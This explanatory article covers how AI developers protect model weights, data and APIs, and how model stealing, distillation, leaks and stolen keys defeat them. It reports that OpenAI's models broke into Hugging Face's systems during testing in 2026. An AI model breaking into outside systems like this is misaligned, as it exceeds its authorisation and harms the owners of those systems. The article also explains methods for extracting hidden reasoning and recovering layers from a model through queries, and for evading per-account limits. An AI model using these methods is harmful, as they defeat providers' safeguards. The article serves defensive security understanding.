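# Access control and environment separation for AI models: protecting weights, data, fine-tuning and APIs

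## What has to be protected and the controls in use

A trained AI model is a set of files. The largest hold the model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere without the developer's safeguards. The developer also holds the training data and code, and the passwords and keys for the machines involved. Access control means deciding which people and programs may reach each of these assets and what they may do with it. Environment separation means keeping the machines, accounts, networks and data for one purpose apart from those for another, so that a mistake or break-in during testing, for example, does not reach the service that customers use.

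Most of these controls come from ordinary computer security. However, in 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, graded the protection of weights by how strong an attacker it could withstand, and lawmakers have since made some of that protection a legal duty. Weights are unusual because a company cannot simply lock them away. OpenAI gave two reasons for this in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*: users' requests must reach the machines that hold the weights, and researchers must load weights onto research machines to develop new models. Both uses create targets for attackers.

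### One model's path

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide for developers, divides a model's life into design, development, deployment and operation. Access control and network separation appear in all four phases, but the assets and the people with a good reason to access them change from phase to phase.

The first thing to protect is the raw data, which developers buy from vendors, collect from open sources or generate artificially. Data engineers then clean and store it, and hardly anyone besides them and their scripts needs write access to the data store. The store may contain personal records or company secrets that an attacker could steal. An attacker could also poison the data by planting examples that teach the model to misbehave, perhaps only when a rare trigger appears. According to *Development-time threats*, guidance from the non-profit security foundation OWASP, some datasets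 are little more than lists of web addresses, and whoever later controls an address can change what the model learns from it. Engineers can detect the change by storing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, and checking the content against it before use.

Pretraining, the long first training run, brings data, code and weights together on one cluster of machines. The training program reads the data and repeatedly updates the weights. Researchers write and adjust the program, and infrastructure engineers keep the cluster running. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a complete copy of the model at that point, so a long run leaves many copies to protect. The cluster also runs a lot of third-party software, and a malicious package can read or alter whatever the training job can. The development chapter of RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* mentions the training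 framework PyTorch and the package manager Conda, and warns that poor management of such dependencies can expose models to attack.

Model weights are kept mainly in specialised data centres but sometimes still on researchers' own hardware, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The ideas behind the code are spread more widely, across laptops, documents and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a stolen method can save a rival years. Network filters do not stop leaks through human routes, such as a careless conversation or a conference talk, which the experts consulted by the paper's RAND team considered highly feasible for attackers of every strength.

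Fine-tuning continues training from a checkpoint on smaller, chosen datasets, often with scores from human raters or automatic graders. Every job reads existing weights and writes new ones. The sensitive assets also include the ratings, the reward functions that turn behaviour into a score, and the system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany each user's request). A small edit to any of these changes how the model behaves, so OWASP advises developers to keep them under version control and have different people write, review and deploy them. A business that fine-tunes a hosted model on its own documents has to upload them to the host's cloud.

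Evaluators then measure what the model can do and whether it is safe to release. They bring test questions and grading code, which someone could tamper with. Many evaluators need only send prompts and read answers, but some need more access. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a specification for the strictest protection of weights, lists training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations) among the work that requires direct access to the weights. Systems that don't need this access stay outside the isolated part of the network.

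The more a company shows outside evaluators, the more can leak. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also identifies the risk that evaluators who work for several developers unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. But limited access can hinder evaluation. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that testers often share a single API endpoint with a cap on requests, and reach the cap before they can run a thorough test.

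A model that passes goes into a model registry, a store that holds each approved version with a record of its origin. Release engineers write to the registry and serving machines read from it. OWASP recommends taking a checksum of the weights, another kind of fingerprint, after training and checking it again before deployment. A cryptographic signature also shows who approved the files. It must also cover the configuration files, inference code and tokenizer (which splits text into units the model can process), because a change to any of these can alter the model's behaviour. Neither check detects poisoning that happened before approval.

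During inference, serving machines load the weights into memory and answer requests, so they need read access to the weights but never write access. Operations engineers restart and update these machines, which seldom requires a copy of the weights. Customers need only the API and a key. Their prompts and uploads are additional sensitive data, and if a developer keeps training on data from live use, the production environment also holds some of the training data.

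### Deciding who may reach an asset

*Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes OpenAI's research clusters and shows most of the steps in use when a researcher wants to load an unreleased checkpoint for an experiment.

The researcher must first have an identity, an account that belongs to one person. Programs get their own accounts, called service accounts. Authentication proves that whoever is using the account is its owner, for instance with a password and a hardware key. OpenAI handles authentication with Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, which assesses the risk of each new session and flags unusual logins.

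The next step is authorisation, in which the system compares the request with rules about what that account may do. Writing rules for each person soon becomes unmanageable, so administrators define roles, which are bundles of permissions for a kind of work, and assign people to them. Under least privilege, each role contains only the permissions the work needs. Broad roles are tempting because they save time. OpenAI built GPT-4 into its permissions service, AccessManager, to make narrow roles easier to find. A user searches for a resource, the model suggests a specific role that grants access to it, and people check the suggestion.

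For storage that holds weights, AccessManager also requires approval from more than one person, and the permission expires after a set period unless somebody renews it. Standing access, by contrast, lasts until somebody removes it. Expiry helps most with forgotten permissions, because an attacker who takes over an account after its permission has expired can't use it to reach the weights. An attacker who takes over the account during an experiment still gets whatever access the researcher has.

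After login, the researcher's programs carry a token, a string that temporarily stands in for the login. Services accept it from whoever presents it, so a copied token works as well as the original until it expires. Encryption keys and service passwords have the same weakness and last longer. OpenAI puts them in a key management service that releases them only to people and programs whose role allows it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022), which adopts the international catalogue of security controls ISO/IEC 27002 unchanged, covers keys from generation to destruction, including the dates on which they start and stop working and a way to revoke them when their users leave. It also rules out writing passwords directly into program code.

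Each step should leave a log entry recording who requested access, who approved it and what the account then read. Logs can help a security team notice suspicious activity, such as someone altering data outside office hours, an example OWASP gives. Logs don't prevent misuse by themselves, and an intruder who can edit them can hide, so people should not control the logs of their own actions. Requests from inside the company network need these checks too. Under the "zero trust" principles in ISO/IEC 27002, systems treat internal requests as if they came from the open internet.

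### Keeping environments apart

Separating environments limits the damage when someone misconfigures an access rule or an attacker steals an account. Under control 8.31 of ISO/IEC 27002, the usual form of this rule, organisations separate their development, test and production environments and secure each one, to protect production systems and data from what developers and testers do. No single person should be able to change both development and production without prior review and approval. Sensitive information should stay out of development and test systems unless those have equivalent controls. Control 8.33 adds that each copy of live data into a test system needs its own authorisation and a log entry, and that the copy must be deleted after the test.

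These controls predate 2022. The Georgia Technology Authority's *Separate Production and Development Environments* (2008), a standard for the US state's computer systems, limited developers in production to troubleshooting, required a record of everything they did there, and required different passwords for the two environments.

Engineers separate environments in layers. Each environment can have its own cloud account, so that an administrator of the test account cannot control production. It can also have its own network segment, with a filter on traffic between segments. P-SSCRM's *Environmental separation*, part of a framework for securing software supply chains, treats model training as an environment separate from development, build, test and deployment. Remote access to the build environment, where source code becomes finished software, should be rare and require approval from several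 people.

Inside an environment, a sandbox confines a single program. Ordinary containers let many programs share one machine, but they all rely on the same operating-system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape its container. OpenAI runs some higher-risk tasks under gVisor, which puts an extra layer of software between the program and the kernel.

A thief who has reached the weights still has to get them out of the network. OpenAI's research network blocks outbound connections except to destinations on an allowlist, and private links to cloud services keep that list short. This matters partly because a thief could still upload the weights to an approved destination that accepts them. Inbound traffic is harder to restrict. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, written by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research in a personal capacity, points out that experiments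 consume large amounts of outside data. Poisoned data can therefore enter a network even when its outbound connections are tightly restricted.

To move work from development to production, a programmer proposes a change and other people review it. An automated pipeline then builds and tests the result, signs it and places it in a registry. Production machines reject anything without a valid signature. The pipeline is itself a target because it holds secrets and its output reaches many machines. OpenAI restricts who can create or start its infrastructure pipelines and requires more than one approval before code enters the deployment branch.

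### Where AI reverses the rule

Control 8.31 assumes that the sensitive assets are in production. In ordinary software, production holds the customer records and developers work with invented data. OWASP points out that AI development typically reverses this, because a model trained on fake data would learn fake patterns. The development environment therefore has to hold real data, much of it sensitive. It also holds the weights, from the first checkpoint on, and code and settings that amount to trade secrets. For this reason, OWASP considers control 8.31 only a partial solution.

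An AI company has more to lose from a break-in to its development environment than from one to production, so the older approach of putting the strongest controls on production leaves the greater risk with weaker protection. An intruder in development can take training data, source code or the model itself. With a private copy of the model, the intruder can also test attacks without the public service's rate limits and detection, then use the ones that work against that service.

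OWASP recommends further separation within development. Data engineers collect and process data in one area, training happens in a second with tighter access, and application programmers work in a third, perhaps with permission to read the data but not to change it. Isolating the training area also lets engineers test incoming data there for poisoning, with tools that an attacker in the less protected areas cannot reach. Where the hardware allows it, confidential computing can hide data and weights even from the engineers who work with them.

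The reversal is less complete for weights than for data, since serving machines hold weights too. The older rules also allowed it as an exception, which is the normal case in AI development. ISO/IEC 27002 permits sensitive information in development if development has equivalent controls, and Georgia's standard required security at least as strong as production's wherever physical separation was not feasible.

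### Why researchers pull the other way

The same level of protection is a greater burden in research than in production. A serving machine does much the same thing all the time, so an engineer can list in advance what it needs. A researcher may need an unfamiliar software package one day and a different checkpoint the next, and often can't predict which. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that exceptions are sometimes vital for research, with other controls to compensate.

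The Apollo Research member describes the daily effects of strict security. Researchers wait for approval before running an experiment or using a tool, and wait again when a false alarm locks their workspace. They cannot export large results that might reveal something about the weights, a restriction that affects interpretability work most. They have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and see fewer results from other teams. Safety research may suffer more than other work because much of it consists of probing the most capable model available. The Apollo Research member still considers these minor drawbacks for a company whose product could cause extreme harm.

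Competition limits how much disruption companies will accept from security controls. The policy researcher Miles Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a measure would be untenable for a company if it slowed research by 50% or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a competitor. The 50% figure is an illustration, and nobody has published a careful measurement of how much a given control slows a laboratory down.

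During testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then required stronger sandboxes for model-written code, tightened network isolation and cut standing privileges. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to the company's frontier research, and a significant number of jobs still could not run in mid-August. Some of the cost and delay probably comes from rebuilding environments that were already in heavy use. A laboratory that separated its environments from the start would avoid this rebuilding, but its daily work would be slower.

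### Which boundary faces which intruder

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment.

Access controls now also have to treat the model itself as a possible intruder. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research. They ranked permission systems for AI agents third in importance among security priorities, and the study of models that attack their own hosting systems fifth in cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell such services, which they disclose, so the exact ranks should be treated with some caution. The Hugging Face break-in is firmer evidence of this threat.

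| Intruder | Likely way in | Boundary meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside thief | A stolen password or token, or a flaw in a machine that faces the internet | Authentication, no public network route to weight storage, an allowlist for outbound traffic |
| Insider | Permissions that come with the job | Narrow roles, expiring grants, approval by a second person, logs under someone else's control |
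| Contractor | An account or endpoint opened for one task | A separate account with an end date, access to that task's data only, no direct weight access |
| Customer | The public API, or files uploaded for fine-tuning | An API that returns output without exposing weights, rate limits, separation between tenants |
| The model's own running code | Commands and tool calls during training, testing or use | A sandbox, no internet route by default, credentials out of the program's reach |

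## From 2019: Offering access through an API instead of releasing the model

Serving customers only through an API was unusual for language models in 2019, when developers often published the weights along with the research paper. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), but published only a much smaller version. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset because, as it explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), people could use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale.

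OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, to give people time to study each one before the next. The first public version was about 8% of the size of the full model, according to MIT Technology Review. In May 2019 OpenAI published a version with 345 million parameters and shared two larger ones, including the full model, with partners in AI and security. By then it believed many others could train a model as capable as the 345-million-parameter version. In November it published the full model's weights. OpenAI said this would help people detect text written by GPT-2, and acknowledged that larger language models had come out since August.

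Staged release let OpenAI decide when outsiders got the weights, but the company couldn't withdraw a version once someone had downloaded it, or see what they did with it. In June 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, only through an API. The company could now turn applicants away, inspect requests, cut off a customer or replace the model for everyone at once. It could also charge for each request, so the arrangement suited the business as well as any safety goal.

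### Structured access

The Oxford researcher Toby Shevlane named this arrangement in *Structured Access* (2022), describing it as "controlled, arm's length interactions" with an AI system, in place of open publication. Shevlane argued that publishing treats software as information, so whoever receives it gets every use of it, including the dangerous ones. But software is also a tool that people can use without owning, so a developer who keeps the model can offer the safe uses and withhold the others.

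For controlled access to work, the developer has to restrict what users do and stop them from removing the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. The second task is very difficult when the software runs on a user's own computer, which is why Shevlane preferred cloud services. The argument assumes that the provider can tell acceptable requests from dangerous ones and that nobody can rebuild the model from its answers, but both assumptions have turned out to be only partly true.

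The main objection is that the provider becomes the gatekeeper for research on its own product. With published weights, a researcher can examine the model's internal computations, repeat an experiment years later and publish an unwelcome result without asking anyone. With an API, the provider decides who gets an account, what they see and how long each version stays available. Google's Gemini, for example, at first showed users its reasoning trace, the text a model writes while it works towards an answer, and some prominent early research on reasoning built on Gemini. Google soon hid the traces, probably because it feared that rivals would train on them, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

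Providers can answer part of this objection by giving selected researchers deeper access, as OpenAI did with its GPT-2 partners, but they still choose who gets it. Shevlane accepted that both the interfaces and the institutions around them needed much more development. The objection is most serious for work on a model's internals, which an ordinary API doesn't expose. It is weaker for tests of behaviour, which anyone with an account can run, although the request caps that Axios described limit those tests.

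### One request, step by step

Suppose a shop's customer-service program asks a hosted model to summarise a complaint. Details differ between providers, but the request usually goes through these steps.

The program opens an encrypted connection and sends the text, the name of a model and an API key. The key is a long random string that the shop created when it set up its account. Some services use a short-lived token instead. The provider looks up the key in its records. A match shows that the sender has a valid key, but the sender could be the shop, a former employee with a copy or a thief.

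Next, the provider checks that the account behind the key is active, in good standing and in a country the provider serves. The key's scope, the list of what it permits, must include the requested model and operation. The shop's key might allow inference but not fine-tuning, so that anyone who copies it can do less damage.

A provider's knowledge of who owns an account depends on what it asked for at sign-up. Email addresses, payment cards and network addresses are easy to fake or rent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a pool of nearly 5,000 false accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet addresses. An identity document is harder to fake, but the provider can't tell from it whether the account holder is passing the model's answers on to someone else.

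Even an honest registration may not show who benefits from the access. According to 蕃新聞's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026), OpenAI and Google confirmed in July 2026 that they served Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which was legal. Anthropic refuses commercial access to Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they are, so the same registration documents can pass one provider's check and fail another's.

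The rate limit comes next. Providers count both requests and tokens, which here are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In one common design, each account has an allowance of B requests that refills at r requests per minute. Over t minutes, the account can send at most B + rt requests. This protects the service from overload and makes heavy use visible, but the provider can't tell from it what the requests are for.

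A router then sends the request to machines running a particular version of the model. The name in the request may be an alias that the provider points to its newest version, so the shop's results can change even if its program doesn't. Routing also lets a provider withdraw a faulty version from everyone, which is impossible with published weights. But the caller normally has no proof of which model answered. Anthropic found that the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had forwarded some of their customers' requests to its model Claude and returned Claude's answers. The customers thought they were using a Moonshot or DeepSeek model, and some had included confidential documents and working passwords.

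Filters check the text before and after the model writes its answer. These are often smaller models called classifiers, trained to recognise kinds of harmful request or output. They can detect text that resembles something the provider wants to block, but the text often doesn't show the caller's purpose. In April 2026, for example, an app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments behind it.

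The provider also logs each request, typically with the time, account, network address, model version and amount of text. It may store the text too. Investigators can use the logs to link accounts that looked unrelated at signup, but when customers go through a reseller, the logs identify only the reseller. Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their text. One platform used a zero-data-retention service to hide the work of life scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve.

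If something goes wrong, the shop can revoke its key or the provider can close the account. Requests then start to fail, usually within moments, but nobody can take back the answers already sent. Closing an account also doesn't stop its owner from opening another. Anthropic banned the life-science platform's accounts in May 2026, and the operator regained access within days.

### Recovering a model from its answers

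Even when all these checks work, the API leaks information about the model, because every answer depends on the weights. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this against two commercial services, BigML and Amazon, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Customers sent in data, such as facts about a loan applicant, and received a predicted category. The services also returned a confidence score, which made the attack easy.

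The simplest case is logistic regression, a model that multiplies each of n inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant c, and converts the total into a probability p. Anyone who knows p can undo the conversion:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + c

The attacker chooses the inputs x and receives p, so only the n weights and the constant are unknown. Each query gives one equation, and n + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them all. A model with 20 inputs takes 21 queries. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, the researchers used a separate method that relied on confidence scores and on services that accepted incomplete inputs.

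The obvious defence was to return only the category, without a score. Tramèr and colleagues showed that an attacker could still choose inputs, collect the categories and train a copy on them. This attack was less effective but could still do harm. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that it took up to 100 times as many queries as solving the equations.

Large language models have billions of parameters, so nobody can solve for all of them this way. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered one layer. The last layer of a language model takes an internal list of d numbers, h, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

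z = Wh

The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but d, the width of the model, is much smaller, so all the lists of scores the model can produce lie in a space of d dimensions. An attacker who collects more than d of these lists can stack them in a table and use standard linear algebra to count the independent directions, which gives d. The same calculation gives W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

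The APIs returned the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but they let customers raise the score of any token. An attacker could work out all the scores by raising one token after another into the top few.

The researchers extracted the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that extracting its matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to make the attack harder.

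A single layer isn't a working model, so this was far from stealing GPT-3.5. Researchers have also recovered other isolated pieces. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) mentions prompts and the decoding algorithm, which picks each next token from the scores. Much of this depended on details that few customers need, such as exact scores. A provider can stop returning those details and still have a useful product, but it has to return the model's answers.

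### Training a rival on the answers

Distillation requires access to a model's responses but not its weights. A developer sends many prompts to a strong model, the teacher, saves the responses and trains a weaker model, the student, to produce similar ones. The student can have a completely different design. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The practice is disputed when a company distils a competitor's model against the terms of service, often through false accounts.

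OpenAI has complained about this since early 2025, when it accused DeepSeek of taking reasoning traces from its models to build R1. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gave the first detailed numbers. It reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fake accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

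In June Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 false accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, as 蕃新聞 reported. Anthropic's September report gave much larger numbers:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | False accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 on the busiest day |
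| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one proxy network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The periods differ in length, so the rows don't show who was most active per day. The Alibaba figure also overlaps with the one in the June letter, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Anthropic had seen no attempts against its Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview models, which the general public can't use.

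The NSA, CISA and FBI described the same practice in their joint advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies (September 2026). They listed GPT, Gemini and Grok models as targets alongside Claude, dated the activity back to at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

That last judgement is harder to support than the numbers of accounts and exchanges. Just Security notes that outsiders can't easily measure how much capability a campaign adds, and that the gain probably varies with the skill being copied and how well the copying company uses the data. One reader, commenting on the post *How to catch a distilled model*, went further than the agencies and saw no practical difference between selling tokens and selling weights, apart from a delay of about four months, and its authors agreed. That view probably goes too far, since a distilled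 model can be much less capable than the original and its developer still has to pay for training. But the original developer can't restrict or withdraw a distilled model, just as it can't with published weights.

### Why limits on each account fail

If one account can send at most B + rt requests in t minutes, N accounts can send N(B + rt). A company that wants more data can open more accounts and keep each one well below its limit. On Alibaba's busiest day, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges. That is an average of at most about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds, which is plausible for a business running an automated program. Xiaomi's accounts averaged about 13 requests a day, fewer than many individual programmers send. A limit low enough to stop accounts like these would make the API useless to ordinary customers.

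The companies usually buy access from proxy services, known in China as "transfer stations", instead of opening accounts themselves. These services create accounts in bulk with false identities and stolen cards, or use API keys stolen from real customers. One such network ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once, replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them, and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated traffic from other customers. When Anthropic banned one of Alibaba's two main pools of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other. The US agencies say companies also spread requests over several AI providers, cloud platforms and resellers, so no single firm sees the whole campaign.

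The content of the requests doesn't necessarily reveal them either. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which a student or a bank might also send. The prompt becomes suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

A detection system therefore has to compare accounts. Anthropic looked for identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and traced some accounts to particular researchers through information attached to their requests. Banning accounts one at a time achieved little, so it has since tried to link suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory suggests watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with unusually high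 use for their price. A careless operation would be easier to detect from these signs than one like Xiaomi's.

Some distillation requires no suspicious account. Proxy services save their customers' conversations with Claude and sell them, and the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts for training. The requests came from people doing real work, so their prompts would look normal whatever they were compared with. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models, and Anthropic concluded that its purpose was to collect the conversations.

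### Making the answers less useful to copy

Since providers can't reliably identify everyone who copies their models, they have also tried to make the output less useful as training data. The reasoning trace is the most useful part because it contains the steps as well as the result, so Claude returns only a summary of it. The journalist 许 (2026) reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that, in Anthropic's tests, a student model trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, while one trained on summaries still scored 71.8%.

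Copiers then looked for ways to get the hidden text. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer by adding a fixed instruction to every request. Another company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and used the few that worked for a larger campaign. The API returned a coded reference to Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, and a customer's program sent the reference back with the next message so that Claude could continue a long conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, put it into a new conversation and got Claude to turn it back into text.

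Anthropic closed off much of this route with a feature called preserved thinking. API accounts created after August 31, 2026 can't change the instructions or messages that come before a piece of reasoning, so they can't move it into a conversation designed to reveal it. Anthropic's classifiers also block extraction attempts, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits, and since September 24 they also pay for blocked requests. This makes trial and error expensive, although a few honest customers will also pay for false alarms.

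Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, estimates that these methods cut the data harvested by distillers by about 90 to 99 percent, though Anthropic calls the evidence early. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) makes clear that the estimate measures the number of reasoning tokens extracted. It therefore gives little information about companies that train on ordinary answers and summaries, and it can't include campaigns that Anthropic failed to detect.

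The US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers so that the answers make worse training data. If the suspicion is wrong, a paying customer gets worse answers without knowing why. The agencies also report that the Chinese companies already test the quality of what they collect to detect such defences.

Stronger protection at one company can also just move the copying elsewhere. Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. It gave up when the safeguards hindered it, and its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's top model, which they considered less protected. Providers also lose revenue when they block copiers. Anthropic said it had given up a meaningful amount by refusing trillions of tokens of their traffic, and 许 reports that it complained that the industry's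 incentives often favour doing nothing.

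## From 2023: Leaked weights, exposed storage and stolen keys

Distillers have to rebuild a model from its answers, but since 2023 AI companies have also lost original files, including weights, chip designs and source code. Few of these losses required hacking skills. Usually someone had been given too much access, or a company had published something by mistake.

### LLaMA and the limits of approving recipients

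In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to outside researchers. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved applicants case by case, and that those it approved could download the weights and fine-tune them as they wished. In early March someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Copies then spread by torrent, a file-sharing method in which downloaders also pass pieces of the file to each other, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Someone also proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own page on the code-hosting site GitHub.

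Meta's only real control was the decision about who received the files. After that, an approved researcher could copy them as easily as a holiday photo. OpenAI took a similar risk when it gave the full GPT-2 to selected partners in 2019, and the risk grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each of n recipients has the same independent chance p of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak is

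1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% chance for each person, which is only an illustration, 100 recipients give a 63% chance of a leak.

The exposure is permanent because nobody can recall the copies. In the US Senate's *Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter* (June 2023), senators worried about spam, fraud and malware asked Meta how it had assessed the risk of the release and how it was updating its policies. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for download rather than restricting access to an API. The licence also allowed most commercial uses, so there was little left to keep secret.

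### The Microsoft link that was valid until 2051

Microsoft's AI researchers also meant to share files, but shared far more than they intended. On GitHub, they told readers to download image-recognition models from an address in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The address contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, which lets anyone with the link access a storage account without logging in.

*38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that the link gave access not only to the models but also to 38 terabytes of private data in the same storage account. The data included backups of two employees' workstations, which contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees.

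The link also allowed visitors to change and delete files. The models were in a format that can run code when opened, so an attacker could have hidden malicious code in a model for other researchers to download. Wiz raised this possibility but did not report that it had happened.

The link first appeared on GitHub on July 20, 2020, with an expiry date of October 5, 2021. The day after it expired, someone renewed it until October 6, 2051. The expiry date meant that someone had to revisit the link after 15 months, but Azure set no maximum, so the renewal could run for 30 years. Wiz found the link on June 22, 2023. Microsoft cancelled it two days later, almost three years after it first appeared, and replaced it on GitHub in July. Microsoft found that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk, according to Fortune (2023).

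### How a link gets around account management

Azure checks this kind of link with a calculation and doesn't look up a user. Each storage account has a secret key, K. To create a link, a program on the employee's own computer takes the scope (which files the link opens), the permissions (what its holder may do) and the expiry date, and computes a signature from them:

signature = HMAC(K, scope, permissions, expiry)

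HMAC is a standard function whose output nobody can compute without K. When someone opens the link, the storage service repeats the calculation and grants access if the signatures match and the link has not expired.

Nothing in the calculation identifies a person. A link that a former employee made two years ago would still work because K is the same, even if the company gave every employee a hardware key and a narrow role, and closed each account on the day its owner left. An administrator reviewing permissions wouldn't find the link, because Azure has no record of it and the storage account still looks private. Logs can show that someone is using a link, but only if the administrator has turned them on for that storage account, at extra cost.

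Even an administrator who knows about a link can't cancel just that link. They have to replace K, which also breaks every other link signed with it, so they have a good reason to delay.

Wiz recommends separate measures for these problems. To narrow the scope, a company can keep files for outsiders in a separate storage account, so even a badly configured link exposes nothing private. To shorten the life of links, it can use a type that lasts at most seven days and is tied to the identity of the employee who created it. For central revocation, it can use links that depend on a policy stored on the server, which an administrator can change to cancel them without changing K. A company can also stop employees from reading K and then replace it, which cancels the old links and prevents new ones of the same kind.

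The right fix depends on what the link is for. A link that expires after seven days may be enough to send a checkpoint to an outside evaluator. Microsoft's researchers wanted a public download page that would work for years, so a short expiry would have been a nuisance, and someone would probably have worked around it. A separate storage account and read-only permission would have prevented nearly all the damage, even with an expiry date in 2051.

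### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, as DeepSeek was becoming famous for R1, Wiz checked which of DeepSeek's machines were reachable from the internet. It found about 30 web addresses, most of them harmless. Within minutes, it found a database that anyone could open in a browser without a password.

One table held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal services. Visitors had full control of the database. Depending on its settings, they might also have been able to read other files on the server, but Wiz did not try this. Nolan (2025) reported the discovery in Fortune two days after Wiz published it, in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*.

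DeepSeek's database had no login and no network filter to keep it off the public internet. Either of these basic controls would have stopped a casual visitor. One of the database's two addresses began with "dev", which usually stands for development. If the name was accurate, real users' conversations were reachable through a development system, which rules on separating environments are supposed to prevent. The name is weak evidence, though, because engineers often keep using old names.

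Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how long the database was open. According to Communications of the ACM, the oldest log entries dated from January 6, and Wiz published its report on January 29. These dates suggest about three weeks, but DeepSeek could have opened the database after January 6, or earlier if it deleted old entries. DeepSeek closed the database promptly once Wiz told it about the problem, but anyone who had copied an API key from the logs could keep using it until somebody revoked it.

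### Stolen keys and resold access

A stolen API key is valuable because its owner pays for whatever the thief does with it. A thief who finds a key in a log or in published code can send a small request to learn which models it reaches. The thief can then set up a proxy, a server that adds the stolen key to buyers' requests and forwards them to the provider. Buyers get an account on the proxy and never see the key, so they can't copy it and stop paying. The thief can charge much less than the official price and still make a profit. When the owner notices the bill and revokes the key, the thief switches to another one.

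Stolen cloud credentials can give a thief more access than a single key. If the credentials belong to an administrator, the thief may be able to turn on more models, raise the spending limit and create new keys, so revoking one key does little to stop them.

Sales of access through stolen keys are hard for the provider to detect because each account belongs to a real customer who passed the identity checks and has probably paid on time for months. A sudden rise in use or a spending cap may reveal the theft, but a careful seller can spread the traffic over many keys. Anthropic found in 2026 that some of the proxy services used by distillers ran on keys stolen from its customers.

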